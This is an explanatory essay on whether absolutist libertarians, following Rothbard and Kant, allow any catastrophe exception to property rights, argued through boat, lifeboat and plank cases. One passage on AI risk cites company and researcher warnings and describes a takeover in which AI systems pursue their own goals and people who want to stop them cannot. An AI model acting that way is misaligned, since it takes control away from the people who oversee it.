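# Libertarians who allow no catastrophe exception to rights, and what they can accept against AI risk

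## What do absolutists claim about rights in a catastrophe?

Libertarianism is a family of views in political philosophy that strictly limits when anyone, including a government, may force people to do things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism*, libertarians accept forcing people to respect the rights of others, but not forcing them to serve the good of society or even their own good. Most people who find that attractive still make exceptions in emergencies. They would break into a locked pharmacy, for example, if that were the only way to save a thousand lives.

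Some libertarians hold absolutism, the view that nobody may ever justly violate a right, however bad the consequences of respecting it. They reject any catastrophe exception, a clause that permits violating rights when nothing else would avert a great enough disaster. They reject it even if the disaster is the end of humanity. The American economist Murray Rothbard (1926–1995), who wanted competing private firms to replace the state's police and courts, gave the view its best-known form. A stricter version draws on Immanuel Kant.

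### The basic terms

Self-ownership is the claim that each person has full control rights over their own body. A punch that would be assault in the street is sport in a boxing ring because the person being hit agreed to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks self-ownership into several rights, two of which are important in emergencies: a right to compensation from anyone who uses you without your consent, and a right to restrain someone who is about to do so.

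People can also come to own things by homesteading, which means being the first to possess or use something unowned. Someone who gathers driftwood from an unowned beach owns the driftwood, and can burn it, sell it or give it away.

The non-aggression principle, or NAP, is the rule that you may use force only against someone who has started or is starting to use force against a person or their property. A woman may shove a man who is pulling at her handbag, but not one who refuses to lend her his umbrella, even in heavy rain. The International Encyclopedia of Political Science (2011) describes the same idea as a very strong presumption against force, with a single exception for force that prevents or punishes violations of self-ownership. Applying the principle requires knowing who owns what, since nobody can tell who started a fight over an umbrella without knowing whose it is. Libertarians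 who hold this principle also count taxation as force, because the state seizes the property of people who refuse to pay.

A side constraint is a limit on what you may do to people in pursuit of any goal, rather than a goal to be promoted. For example, you may not pick one pocket even if doing so would stop three others from being picked. The term comes from the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is the most widely read libertarian work in academic philosophy. He argued that rights are side constraints because people lead separate lives. If I skip lunch to afford a better dinner, I go hungry but also get to eat the dinner. When a crowd sacrifices one man for the general good, he loses and other people gain, and there is no larger being that benefits overall.

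The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* identifies a gap in this argument. The fact that your gain does not cancel out my loss may show that I have no reason to sacrifice myself for you, but it does not by itself show that other people wrong me if they sacrifice me for your benefit. Nozick offers suggestive material for that further step but no compelling case.

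### One boat and four answers

Suppose a river has broken through the levee above a city. The only object large enough to plug the gap is a boat moored nearby. Its owner, a stranger who had nothing to do with the flood, is standing on the deck and refuses to let you use it. You can take the boat and sink it in the gap, or you can let the people in the city drown.

An absolutist holds that you may not justly take the boat. You may plead with the owner, offer him any price, or promise to tell the world what he did. If you take it anyway, you are a thief, and on Rothbard's view, which he worked out for seats in a lifeboat, the owner may resist you by force and prosecute you afterwards. You owe him restitution, which is repayment to the victim rather than a fine paid to the state, and you also face punishment unless he pardons you. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of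 Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, quotes the libertarian legal theorist Randy Barnett as saying that "compensation does not make an aggression permissible or justified."

The example puts the owner on deck so that he can refuse explicitly. If he were away and out of reach, many defenders of strong rights would let you act on a guess about what he would have said, much as a doctor on an aeroplane treats a passenger who has fainted. Warren reports that virtually every natural-rights theorist accepts some allowance of this kind, though he is somewhat sceptical of it himself. The allowance does not apply when the owner has explicitly refused.

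Absolutists hold that people may not violate rights even to prevent a catastrophe. On the threshold view, rights bind until the harm of respecting them passes some level, after which you may override them. Saving one drowning swimmer might not justify taking someone's boat, but saving a drowning city probably would. Warren's "bounded absolute rights" also allow violations when moral catastrophe is imminent. Nozick left the question open, writing that he hoped largely to avoid the question whether people may violate rights to prevent "catastrophic moral horror".

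Presumptive libertarianism holds that there is a strong but defeasible presumption against violating rights. It sets no threshold at which the rules change, but requires a reason good enough for the particular violation. Saving one swimmer may well justify taking a boat, though not taking a kidney. The philosopher Michael Huemer is the view's best-known defender. In Cato Unbound's *Plausible Libertarianism* (2013), the economist Bryan Caplan praises him for starting from a belief nearly everyone already holds, that attacking or robbing a peaceful person is wrong in ordinary circumstances. Huemer rejects absolutism outright. In a passage reproduced in Bet On It's *Huemer's Common-Sense Libertarianism*, he writes that the "sufficiently important needs of others" may override a person's rights. Absolutists suspect that such a presumption weakens with use, and *Defending the Non-Aggression Principle*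 contains the complaint that classical liberals made so many exceptions that their presumption of liberty meant almost nothing.

Defenders of either view can say that you still owe something once the city is safe. In *Permissible Right-Infringement, Part 3*, Frederick (2013) argues that a hiker who breaks into a locked mountain cabin to survive a blizzard acts permissibly but still wrongs the owner, and so owes him amends. If the owner was at home and turned her away, he also did wrong and owes her an apology. By the same reasoning, you would owe the stranger the price of his boat, and he would owe the city an apology for refusing.

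Consequentialism judges an act by its results alone. You should take the boat, and in principle you should take it even to save a slightly better boat, if the overall result is better after counting the fear and bad habits that theft encourages. You don't owe the owner payment for its own sake, but you should pay him if doing so does some good, for instance by keeping other owners willing to moor near the levee. Few libertarians accept this view completely. The economist David Friedman leans towards it, but he prefers to treat respect for rights as one value among several, which the others sometimes outweigh.

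### What "absolute" can mean

"Rights are absolute" can express three different claims. The first is that the right is never extinguished, so a boat still belongs to its owner during a flood and does not become common property. The second is that violating the right is always unjust and punishable, so the owner may resist someone who takes the boat and a court may convict the taker. The third is that violating the right is always morally wrong, so a decent person would leave the boat alone even if taking it would save a city.

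Rothbard accepts the claims about ownership and punishment but declines to make the claim about morality. In his chapter on emergencies, reprinted as Mises Daily's *Lifeboat Situations*, he writes that whether a desperate man should throw someone out of a lifeboat is "not the proper concern of a theory of political ethics." His theory covers only what counts as a crime and who may use force against whom. Warren's article is friendly to Rothbard but defines absolute rights by the stronger claim that crossing a person's boundary without consent is "morally wrong". An argument that defeats Warren's definition might therefore not apply to Rothbard.

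A puzzle about Frederick's hiker, which goes back to the philosopher Joel Feinberg, shows how far the word can mislead. Shafer-Landau, in *Specifying Absolute Rights*, sets it out as four statements. For the boat they run like this:

1. The owner has an exclusive right to the boat.
2. So everyone else has a duty not to use it without his permission.
3. So it is impermissible for anyone else to use it without his permission.
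4. But it is permissible to sink it in the gap and save the city.

Each statement looks true, but they cannot all be true. A strict Kantian rejects the claim that you may sink the boat. Frederick accepts the owner's right and your duty to respect it, but thinks another duty can outweigh that one, so he denies that the duty alone determines what you may do. Rothbard could say that "permissible" has two senses, and that sinking the boat is impermissible as a matter of justice but may still be the right thing for you to do. That removes the contradiction, but it means that under his theory of justice the best available act may be impermissible.

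Shafer-Landau gives up the first statement. He thinks every right has its exceptions written into it, so the owner never had a right to keep his boat from people in this sort of emergency, and nobody ever overrides a right. He therefore calls all rights absolute and would let you take the boat. Frederick denies that rights are absolute and insists that you wrong the owner by taking it. Drawing on the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, he objects that if exceptions are written into rights, rights can't help you decide who may take the boat, because you must decide that before you can say what right its owner had. Shafer-Landau replies that the exceptions could be few and general, so you could state the right first and apply it afterwards. A right with a general exception for emergencies doesn't help Rothbard, because he rejects that exception.

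The philosopher Roderick Long, who defends strong property rights, usually avoids the word "absolute" because he finds it so confusing. In *The Bleeding-Heart Absolutist Strikes Back* (Cato Unbound, 2012), he compares a right to hit anything you like with a right to hit anything except other people. You could call the narrower right less absolute, or equally absolute but covering fewer actions. Long thinks a right just is a claim that overrides other considerations, so once we agree that a man has a right to his boat, we have already agreed that it should be respected. The dispute is then about which rights people have.

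Much of the debate about catastrophes depends on which of these claims a writer has in mind. Someone who thinks that taking the boat is always morally wrong will struggle to answer whether he would let a city drown. A Rothbardian can answer that he would take the boat and then stand trial. But his position is awkward too, because it lets the one man who refused to help decide whether the rescuer of a million people is punished.

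### Where the disaster comes from

The cause of the flood doesn't change the absolutist's answer about the boat, but it heavily affects what he may do to other people.

If a saboteur is about to blow up the levee, the non-aggression principle (NAP) permits force against him, including lethal force if nothing less will stop him, because he is starting an attack on everyone downstream. Absolutists can therefore allow force in many end-of-the-world scenarios. Warren draws the line with a pair of cases: you may kill a mad scientist to save the world, since he is the source of the danger, but you may not torture an innocent child because Martian blackmailers demand it.

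Now suppose the cause was rain. There is no attacker, so the NAP allows force against nobody. The legal scholar Sasha Volokh similarly wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Asteroid defense and libertarianism* that an asteroid strike, like a lightning strike, does not obviously violate anyone's rights. Volokh is not an absolutist, since he accepts taxes that pay for police and courts, but he doubted, with some discomfort, that he could justify taxing people to stop an asteroid.

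The last kind of catastrophe comes from people taking risks for profit. For example, a power company might keep its upstream reservoir above the safety line so that it can sell more electricity. The company has flooded nobody and may never do so, but if the dam fails, the flood will be the company's doing, unlike a flood caused by rain. Warren would allow force only against acts that a reasonable person would judge to be aggression already under way, such as a robber trying to enter a house, and not against people who have merely made aggression more likely, such as known robbers meeting for pizza. He admits that this rule would not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous scientific experiments, and it does not obviously cover the overfilled reservoir either.

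So does much of the work on artificial intelligence, according to people who do it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, warned prospective shareholders in October 2026 of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the technology it sells. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, puts the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the danger of AI systems taking over looked "more like a 10% risk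 than a 1% risk" over the next year. In a lecture reported by Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, he explained that a takeover would mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals ran things on Earth and that people who wanted to stop them could not.

A person who uses a model to build a weapon and attack a city is an ordinary aggressor, like the saboteur, and absolutists can support stopping him by force. The engineers who train the model are more like the power company. A government that thought the risk too high would normally ban their work and enforce the ban with fines and prison, which is force against people who have not yet harmed anyone. An absolutist who wants the risk reduced must either show that building such a system already counts as aggression or find ways to reduce the risk without violating the engineers' rights.

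## How does Rothbard handle life-and-death emergencies?

Rothbard (1982) devoted a five-page chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty* to emergencies, in reply to critics who think that a sinking ship refutes any theory of absolute rights. In their example, the ship's lifeboat has eight seats, and more than eight people want to get in. If there are twelve, four will drown whatever anyone does, so a theory that gives everyone a right to live seems to contradict itself.

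Rothbard avoids the contradiction by denying that anyone has a right to live in that sense. He thinks "right to life" is a bad phrase, because it suggests that one passenger may use another's body or property to stay alive. Each passenger instead has a right of self-ownership, and he can drown without anyone violating it.

### Who owns the boat?

For Rothbard, the vital question in a lifeboat emergency is who owns the boat. He needs an answer if rights are to be absolute, because two absolute rights to the same seat cannot both prevail. David Gordon's *Contemporary Currents in Libertarian Political Philosophy*, a survey written shortly before the book came out, explains that Rothbard prevents such conflicts by treating every right as a right to control some particular thing. A man who falsely shouts "Fire!" in a crowded theatre is on someone else's property and has no right to shout there,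 so free speech does not conflict with the audience's safety. In the same way, if each seat in the boat has one owner at a time, two passengers can never both have a right to the same seat.

If the boat's owner or his captain is alive, he may fill the seats however he likes, whether with women and children, whoever comes first, or his seven best friends. Rothbard says we may think his choice immoral but must concede his right to make it. If the owner has died but announced rules beforehand, those rules still hold.

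If the boat's owner died in the wreck and left no rules, Rothbard treats the boat as abandoned and applies the homesteading rule for unowned things, so the first eight people to reach it own their seats. Swimmers may race to the boat, but hitting a rival on the way is assault. A ninth swimmer who drags someone out is an aggressor, and may be a murderer if that person drowns.

Rothbard's rule gives places in the lifeboat to whoever reaches them first, which favours strong swimmers and people whose cabins were near the boat. He replies that no solution will be humane and that the others are worse. A law of women and children first would give men lesser rights than women. A law that saved superior minds would need someone to decide who was superior, and he quotes Lord Coleridge, the judge in an 1884 case of cannibalism at sea, asking who is to judge. He also dismisses drawing lots, which an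 American court had suggested in 1842, because nobody had properly explained why blind chance is fair. But nobody has explained why rewarding fast swimmers is fair either. He would do better to defend first possession without claiming that it is fair. The rule already governs driftwood and unclaimed land, and people can apply it without ranking the passengers.

The case is harder for Rothbard if the boat's owner has an heir on shore. Rothbard lets the heirs of a drowned passenger inherit his claim against whoever threw him out, so the owner's heirs should presumably inherit the boat. In that case the boat was never unowned, and the eight people in it are using someone else's property without asking. Rothbard could reply that the heir can't be reached and would surely agree to the rescue. But he writes that the boat counts as abandoned "at least temporarily for the emergency", and ownership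 that lapses during an emergency is close to what he set out to deny.

Rothbard took his simplest case from the philosopher Eric Mack, and Kant had discussed it in 1797. Two shipwrecked men are swimming towards a plank that can support only one of them. In Rothbard's view, whoever reaches it first owns it for the occasion. The other may not throw him off, and neither may hold the other back while they swim. Rothbard gives no rule for two men who grab it at the same moment.

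### What Smith ought to do, and what others may do to him

Rothbard calls the owner of the boat Jones, and we can call the man Jones turns away Smith. Smith will drown unless he forces his way in. Should he force his way in?

Rothbard declines to say what Smith ought to do, which he considers a question of personal morality. A theory of rights, he says, is concerned only with whether Smith invades somebody's rights. Smith "may or may not be acting morally", but he does invade somebody's rights, so Rothbard considers him a criminal aggressor either way.

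Jones, or a guard he has hired, may therefore push Smith back into the sea. If Smith gets in anyway and they reach land, Jones may prosecute him. If Smith threw someone out to make room, the dead passenger's heirs may prosecute him too. Jones and the heirs may pardon him because the circumstances were unusual, but they do not have to.

In his chapter on contracts, Rothbard says that each creditor may forgive only his own debt, and that a majority of creditors may not forgive on behalf of the rest. If the right to punish belongs to the victim as a debt belongs to a creditor, it should work the same way, and nobody else should be able to pardon the offender. Suppose Smith saved seven people in an overloaded boat by throwing out an eighth. The seven could not pardon him, though they could pay his lawyer and ask the dead man's widow for mercy.

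Rothbard therefore treats Jones's right as absolute for questions of ownership and punishment, but leaves the moral question open. Gordon thinks Rothbard goes further and holds that Smith has no duty to die for the sake of Jones's rights. On that reading, others may justly punish Smith for something he had no moral obligation to avoid, and Gordon says Rothbard accepts this.

Someone can do the best thing available and still be rightly punished for it, odd as that sounds. A footballer who handles the ball on the goal line may be doing the best thing for his team, and the referee is still right to send him off. But the footballer only misses the rest of the match. The punishment for murder is much more serious, so it needs a better justification than that the man broke the rules.

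Rothbard cites the philosopher Herbert Morris, who wrote the 1968 essay "Persons and Punishment," for support. Morris mainly argued that wrongdoers have a right to be punished, and that a system of punishment respects them more than a system of therapy would, according to *The right to punishment*, a set of Pomona College class notes. Rothbard takes from him the point that someone with a good moral reason to invade a right has still invaded it, and is therefore open to punishment.

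Other philosophers agree that the right survives but do not conclude that someone who infringes it deserves a criminal's punishment. Shafer-Landau lists Morris himself among those who think that people can be justified in infringing a right. According to John Chapman's summary, the philosopher Loren Lomasky thinks that the hiker in the cabin is justified in this way, and that compensation puts things right with the owner. So if Jones's right is still in force, Smith plausibly owes Jones something. Rothbard needs a further argument to show that Smith deserves a criminal's punishment, and he does not give one in the lifeboat chapter. Walter Block, a follower of Rothbard, later gave that punishment a much larger role.

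### The dispute with Eric Mack

Some libertarians who otherwise defend property rights think that Jones's right lapses if Smith would die unless he violated it. Rothbard calls them "contextualists" and uses Mack as his example. They argue from Rothbard's own premises. He derives self-ownership from what people need to survive and flourish. People live by thinking and choosing, he argues, so others must leave them free to do this. The contextualists say that if rights exist because they help people live, it is ridiculous to tell Smith to die for them.

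Mack's early version rested on ethical egoism, the view that each person ought to do whatever best serves his own overall interest. Gordon explains that Mack derived rights from egoism by arguing that treating a man as raw material implies that he ought not to pursue his own interest, which contradicts egoism. But in a lifeboat, coercing someone may be the only way to serve your own interest, and then the obligation not to coerce lapses. Gordon objects that an egoist who could save himself only by torturing a crowd would apparently have a duty to torture them, provided he was not prone to remorse.

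Rothbard replies that Mack's example sets property rights against prudence, and that only an egoist thinks prudence settles what is moral. This is a fair answer to an egoist, but it doesn't work against someone who seizes the boat to rescue a stranger's children, because he is risking his life for other people and has a moral reason to do so. Rothbard must then rely on his main reply, that contextualists confuse what a person should do with whether he invades a right.

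The main reply is hard to reconcile with an earlier page of the same book, where Rothbard adopts the Jesuit philosopher James Sadowsky's definition of a right. On that definition, a man has a right to do something when it would be immoral for anyone else to stop him by force. If Jones has a right to keep Smith out of the boat, then it is immoral for Smith to force his way in, and Rothbard cannot leave the moral question open. If it is not immoral for Smith to force his way in, Jones has no right to keep him out, as the contextualists say.

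Rothbard could resolve the problem by reading "immoral" in the definition as "unjust", but he would then have to explain what makes force unjust without appealing to its being wrong. Or he could keep the definition and admit that Smith does wrong, but then he would have to tell Smith to drown. The first option fits the rest of the book better, since Rothbard consistently separates a man's right from the morality of how he uses it. But he drew that distinction for people like Jones, who may be within his rights and still a brute for turning Smith away. He would have to extend it to Smith, who has no right to the seat.

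Mack continued to defend an exception in *Non-Absolute Rights and Libertarian Taxation* (2006). He wrote that someone in dire straits through no fault of his own seems to be permitted to seize property or trespass to escape, and that property rights are in this sense not absolute. He treats this as a dispensation from the normal obligation to respect property, and asks how dire the circumstances must be. Such a dispensation would more easily justify taking an empty seat than taking one from a passenger.

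### Is an ethic for normal life exempt from the test?

Before giving these rulings, Rothbard argues that he does not need to. He says ethics is for the way people generally live, and lifeboat situations are rare and abnormal, so they are "hardly a valid test" of a theory of rights. He compares them to the case of a parent who sees two of his children drowning and can save only one. Few people, he argues, would conclude from this case that the principle of saving one's child from drowning is false.

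The comparison does not quite fit. The parent cannot save both children, and nobody rejects a principle because it is sometimes impossible to follow in full. Smith, however, can fully respect Jones's rights, though he will drown if he does. The critics object that this is too much to ask of him, and the example of the children does not address that objection.

Rothbard also calls lifeboats a bad test of his theory and then rules on them, which is awkward. He can convict Smith only if the theory covers emergencies as well as normal life, and in that case critics may judge it by what happens to Smith under it. Rothbard can reply that a rule justified by ordinary cases may still bind people in strange ones. Towns put up traffic lights because of daytime traffic, for example, but drivers must also stop for them at four in the morning. This position is coherent and probably the best reading of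 him, though most of us would still want ambulances to be exempt from the traffic rule.

Anyone who calls a rule absolute has to defend it in extreme cases, however strange. Duncan Whitmore (2022), in *Lifeboat Situations: Freedom in Times of Emergency*, defends Rothbard's position and accepts that extreme cases are a good way to test a rule, but he asks that we also consider how likely they are. In one case, which he takes from Block, a man falls from a balcony, catches a flagpole ten floors down and hears the owner of that flat order him to let go. Whitmore agrees that the man commits aggression if he climbs inside. He replies that this hardly ever happens, and that an owner who would give that order is as improbable as the fall, since her family, friends and employer would shun her.

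Whitmore adds that an exception for the flagpole case would not justify the whole modern state. That is true, but it is a defence of presumptive libertarianism, because a rule with even one exception is not absolute.

His argument about incentives is better. If people could make others bear the cost of their emergencies, he says, they would be more careless on balconies and prepare less carefully for the woods. He would rather they bought insurance, including policies that would compensate anyone a desperate policyholder aggressed against. The argument works well for careless hikers, but not for people who had no part in causing the danger, such as the residents of a city below a failing levee.

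Rothbard argues in a footnote that free markets make people richer, and that richer people less often have to fight over something they need to survive. A prosperous shipping line, for example, can afford more lifeboats. He admits that this economic point does not fully answer questions of right and justice.

### Huemer's challenge: emergencies may not stay rare

Prosperity comes with new technology, though, and Michael Huemer, a libertarian, thinks new technology will make disasters easier to cause. *The Case for Tyranny* (Huemer 2020) presents this as an argument against liberty that he finds hard to answer.

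Huemer expects technologies to keep getting more powerful and cheaper to use, and he thinks people can turn almost any of them to harm. The fuel that carries a jet's passengers across an ocean also lets hijackers destroy a skyscraper. A cheap device for editing genes might let an amateur design a cute, long-lived kitten, or a virus that spreads like Covid-19 and kills like AIDS. If these trends go far enough, one person will be able to kill everyone at little cost, and among eight billion people somebody will want to. Huemer told a reader he was almost certain that humanity would be gone within a year if any individual could destroy it.

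His arithmetic makes even tiny risks serious. If humanity lasts another million years, with eight billion people alive at any time and an average lifespan of 80 years, 100 trillion people are still to come. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction then means an expected loss of 100 million lives.

Huemer considers having governments tightly control the most dangerous technologies, or having people build defences against them, but he doubts that anyone can foresee every threat. The remaining option he describes is to monitor everyone all the time, including government officials, and he asks his readers for a better idea.

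A world that anyone with a home laboratory could end poses a bigger problem for Rothbard's argument from rarity than another lifeboat story would. Rothbard said he was framing an ethic based on human nature and "the nature of the world". In such a world, the danger would be part of how people generally live, so he could not set it aside as abnormal. His footnote would not help either, because the economic growth that pays for more lifeboats also pays for the home laboratories.

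Rothbardians have a good answer when someone tries to release a deadly virus. He is an aggressor, so others may stop him by force, and no lifeboat problem arises. But monitoring people to find him would conflict with rights, because it would fall on billions who plan no harm.

The state doing the monitoring might itself be the greater danger. One of Huemer's readers wrote that the state has historically been a small group's best means of ruining whole peoples. Huemer agreed that governments create such risks, but he thinks a large group is far less likely to choose extinction than the craziest of eight billion individuals. Another reader expected a free market to find vaccines faster than officials would. Huemer's general view is that attackers have the advantage, as in the Cold War, when building more missiles cost less than building a system to stop them. A third reader pointed out that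 Huemer's own book defending anarchism had instead assumed that defence costs less than attack.

Drawing on Robert Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan*, the philosopher Tibor Machan argues that once a government has emergency powers, limits on it are nearly impossible to restore, and more and more things come to count as emergencies. For example, officials who put a camera in every home to catch one lunatic would soon find other uses for the cameras.

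These are strong objections to mass surveillance, but the ones about bad government and better vaccines are predictions about what works. Anyone who relies on those predictions has agreed to argue about results, and the predictions give no reason to refuse a small, well-guarded violation of rights that really would prevent extinction. An absolutist might do better to drop the argument from rarity. Rothbard's ruling on Smith does not depend on it, since Smith invades Jones's right however often ships sink.

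### If everyone dies unless someone aggresses

Dropping it creates a problem, however, because Rothbardians reject a rival theory on the ground that it would kill everyone. Gordon quotes Rothbard's objection that a world in which everybody owns an equal share of everybody else "spells death for the human race." Hans-Hermann Hoppe explains in his introduction to *The Ethics of Liberty* that nobody could do anything without first getting every other owner's permission, and nobody could give permission, since that means using a voice that belongs to everyone. Hoppe concludes that mankind would die out at once, and that the theory is therefore not a human ethic.

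A critic can apply the same test to Jones's rights. Suppose everyone on Earth will die unless Smith takes something that belongs to Jones, and Jones refuses. Since Jones would die too, he would have to be suicidal or, more plausibly, not believe in the danger. Hoppe could answer that shared ownership would kill everybody even in normal times, while Jones's rights are harmless until some outside disaster arrives. That difference is real, but this answer repeats the argument from normal life, which is weaker if Huemer is right about where technology is heading.

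If Smith takes the thing and succeeds, Rothbard's ruling is fairly easy to accept. Everyone survives, including Jones, who may then prosecute or pardon Smith. But Jones also has the right to resist while Smith is taking it. Whitmore says that defenders may use no more force than they need, and he doubts that a libertarian court would allow deadly force against the man on the flagpole. That limit is little help here, because a guard can stop Smith without deadly force. The guard would be within his rights to hold Smith back until it is too late to prevent the disaster, and everyone would die.

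If Smith leaves Jones's property alone, he violates nobody's rights and, by Rothbard's standard, does no injustice. The prospect of a pardon softened Rothbard's ruling on the lifeboat, but that prospect depended on there being survivors. Here nobody survives, so there is no court to hear a case, no victim to bring one and no heir to inherit a claim. Jones's right also ends when he dies. Rothbard says that only the living can have property rights when he rejects wills that forbid later owners to sell family land. Smith's restraint therefore protects Jones's ownership only for the time the two of them have left, which may be a few hours. Rothbard treats whether Smith ought to show that restraint as a personal question and declines to answer it.

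## Does Kant support refusing every exception?

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) thought that someone who kills an innocent person to save his own life does wrong, however great the danger. Absolutists can also quote to good effect his famous lines about putting justice before survival. But Kant gave the state powers that no Rothbardian would accept, and he allowed it to depart from what justice demands in one emergency.

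### "Though the world perish"

The Latin proverb *fiat justitia, pereat mundus* means "let justice be done, though the world perish." In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant calls it true, if a little overblown, but he paraphrases it to mean that justice should prevail even if all the rogues in the world die as a result. He adds that the world will not end from having fewer wicked people in it.

That assurance doesn't help anyone facing a flood or an asteroid. Kant takes the proverb to mean that rulers, whom he is addressing, may not deny anyone's rights out of dislike for that person or sympathy for someone else, and that policy must start from what is right rather than from the prosperity it might bring. He assumes that a ruler who follows this advice will not destroy mankind, and he does not consider what the ruler should do if that assumption is false.

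Other passages in the essay support absolutists more strongly. Kant rejects any halfway right that depends partly on usefulness, and says that rulers must hold human rights sacred however much they must sacrifice. He also ranks the unconditional duty to respect people's rights above the conditional duty to help them, so anyone who wants the pleasure of doing good must first be certain that he has violated nobody's right. By that ranking, you may not take the stranger's boat even to save the city.

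Kant denies that even huge benefits could justify colonists' seizing inhabited land. In *The Science of Right*, an English version of his 1797 *Doctrine of Right*, he considers the argument that whole continents would have stayed almost empty if colonists had respected the first inhabitants' possession of the land. He agrees that those regions are now "magnificently peopled", but still calls the seizures unjust because the argument lets a good end justify any means.

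### The murderer at the door

Kant's most notorious refusal of an exception concerns lying. Moran and von Platz explain in *On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy* that his short 1797 essay answers the writer Benjamin Constant, who had challenged the principle that lying is always wrong. Kant holds that if a murderer asks whether your friend is hiding in your house, and you cannot avoid answering, you must tell the truth.

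Kant argues that every lie weakens people's trust in statements, on which contracts and the rights based on them depend. He adds that a liar is answerable for whatever follows. Suppose you tell the murderer that your friend has gone out, and your friend has in fact slipped out without your knowing. If the murderer leaves, meets your friend in the street and kills him, Kant thinks you share the blame.

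According to Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, Kant's essay on the murderer at the door has done more than anything else he wrote to scare students off his moral theory, and interpreters have called it "grotesque" and "morally perverse". Many Kantians therefore look for a way to avoid its conclusion. Korsgaard, in *The Right to Lie*, worries that Kant leaves us powerless against evil, and finds that his own tests give different answers about the case. One test rules out plans that would stop working if everyone in the same position followed them. Most lies fail it because nobody would believe them. The lie to the murderer passes, because he thinks you don't know what he intends and would believe your answer even if everybody lied to murderers. Kant's rule that we must treat people as ends is stricter and still forbids the lie. Korsgaard proposes keeping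 the stricter rule as an ideal and allowing departures from it when we deal with evil people.

Alan Donagan, who defended a broadly Kantian morality in *The Theory of Morality* (1977), allowed no exceptions to his rule against lying but narrowed what it covers, as Shafer-Landau does with property rights. The rule forbids people to say what they do not believe when responsible people are communicating freely, so it does not forbid lying to a murderer who demands his victim's address. Neither Donagan's solution nor Korsgaard's helps much with the flooded city. Korsgaard's allowance is for dealing with wrongdoers, and the owner of the boat did not cause the flood.

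Libertarians do not need the essay to be absolutists about rights. They can reject everything Kant says about lying and still refuse to let you take the boat. The non-aggression principle permits lying to the murderer, because the lie takes nothing from him. In *The Science of Right*, Kant writes that people have a right to tell others things, true or false, because the listeners can decide whether to believe them. As a matter of law, he counts a falsehood as a lie only if it directly infringes someone's right, such as a false claim that that person signed a contract. He also accepts force against an unjust attacker, so his view oddly allows you to hit the murderer with a poker but not to tell him that your friend is out.

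### The last murderer in prison

Kant's passages on punishment look closer to what absolutists want. He imagines an island people who agree to break up their society and scatter across the world. He says they ought to execute the last murderer in their prison before they leave, so that everyone sees what such deeds deserve and the people do not share in his guilt. The execution would not protect anyone on the island, because everyone is leaving.

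A few lines earlier, Kant attacks the saying that it is better for one man to die than for the whole people to perish. If justice perishes, he writes, "human life would no longer have any value in the world." His example is a proposal to spare condemned criminals if they agree to dangerous medical experiments and survive. Doctors might learn something that helps everyone, but he thinks a court should reject the proposal with scorn.

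Both passages are about sparing the guilty, whereas the man with the boat is innocent, but an absolutist can reasonably extend them to him. If the good of the whole people cannot excuse a court from punishing a murderer, it is hard to see how it could excuse anyone for harming an innocent person. Kant supports this when he says that a court must find someone guilty before it considers what use his punishment might be.

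Yet the same chapter contains something close to a catastrophe exception. If a murder has so many accomplices that executing them all would leave the state with hardly any subjects, Kant lets the sovereign act as judge in this "case of necessity" and impose another sentence, such as deportation. He does not want the state to destroy itself and return everyone to a condition without public justice. Mertens (2017), in *Emergencies and Criminal Law in Kant's Legal Philosophy*, finds it astonishing that Kant lets concern for the state's future override a punishment he has called categorical. Mertens also asks why the people may not rebel against a ruler who endangers the state, if the sovereign may set the law aside to save it.

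An absolutist can reply that the sovereign only softens a penalty, attacks nobody innocent, and acts to preserve a system of justice rather than to make people happier. But Kant says elsewhere that leaving subjects unpunished for crimes against one another does the greatest possible wrong to the victims. So he seems to permit a grave wrong to a few people because justice for everyone would otherwise collapse. Someone who wants to take one boat to prevent human extinction could argue much the same, since extinction would end public justice too. Rothbard would refuse both the sovereign and the person who takes the boat, because he lets only the victim or the victim's heirs pardon the offender.

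### The plank

Kant's fullest discussion of an emergency concerns two shipwrecked men and a plank that can hold only one. One man has saved himself on the plank, and the other, who is drowning, pushes him off. To plead necessity is to claim that a wrong was excused or justified because it was the only way to avoid a greater harm. Some natural-law lawyers had gone further and claimed a right of necessity, under which the drowning man may kill.

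Kant denies that any such right exists. Killing the man on the plank is not self-defence, because he has attacked nobody. Kant says that a right to kill him would involve a contradiction, but does not spell it out. Mertens suggests how the argument goes. If the drowning man had a right to the plank, the man on it would have a duty to give way. But an innocent person who is attacked has a right to defend himself, so the man on the plank would have both a duty to give way and a right to resist.

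A critic could say that having a "right" to something sometimes means only that you do no wrong by trying to get it. Two anglers may both try for the same fish, and neither has to let the other have it. In this sense, both men could have a right to the plank without contradiction. Kant would answer that a right is always a title to compel, and the two men cannot each have a title to compel the other. On his usage, then, neither man has a right to the plank in the situation the critic describes.

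So far Kant agrees with Rothbard, who also thinks that whoever throws the first man off the plank violates his right. Kant adds that no criminal law can impose death on the killer. A threat works only if people fear the penalty more than what they are trying to escape. The threat of execution could not stop the drowning man, because he will certainly die if he does nothing, while a court might never catch or convict him and could at worst kill him later. Kant concludes that the killer is to blame but exempt from punishment. He complains that lawyers have confused this exemption with lawfulness, and he insists that necessity cannot make a wrong act lawful.

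*Kant and the Supposed Right of Necessity* (2026), a book on this passage, calls the argument "curious". The argument is surprising from Kant, who says that courts must punish people only because they have committed crimes, but here excuses a killer because a threat would not have deterred him. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein has defended the passage, and Marshall, in *Life or Death on a Plank*, agrees with him that it makes more sense within Kant's wider theory, where the issue is what the law can legitimately demand of us. A defender could say that criminal law is meant to prevent wrongs as well as punish them, so the law loses part of its authority to carry out a threat that could not deter anyone.

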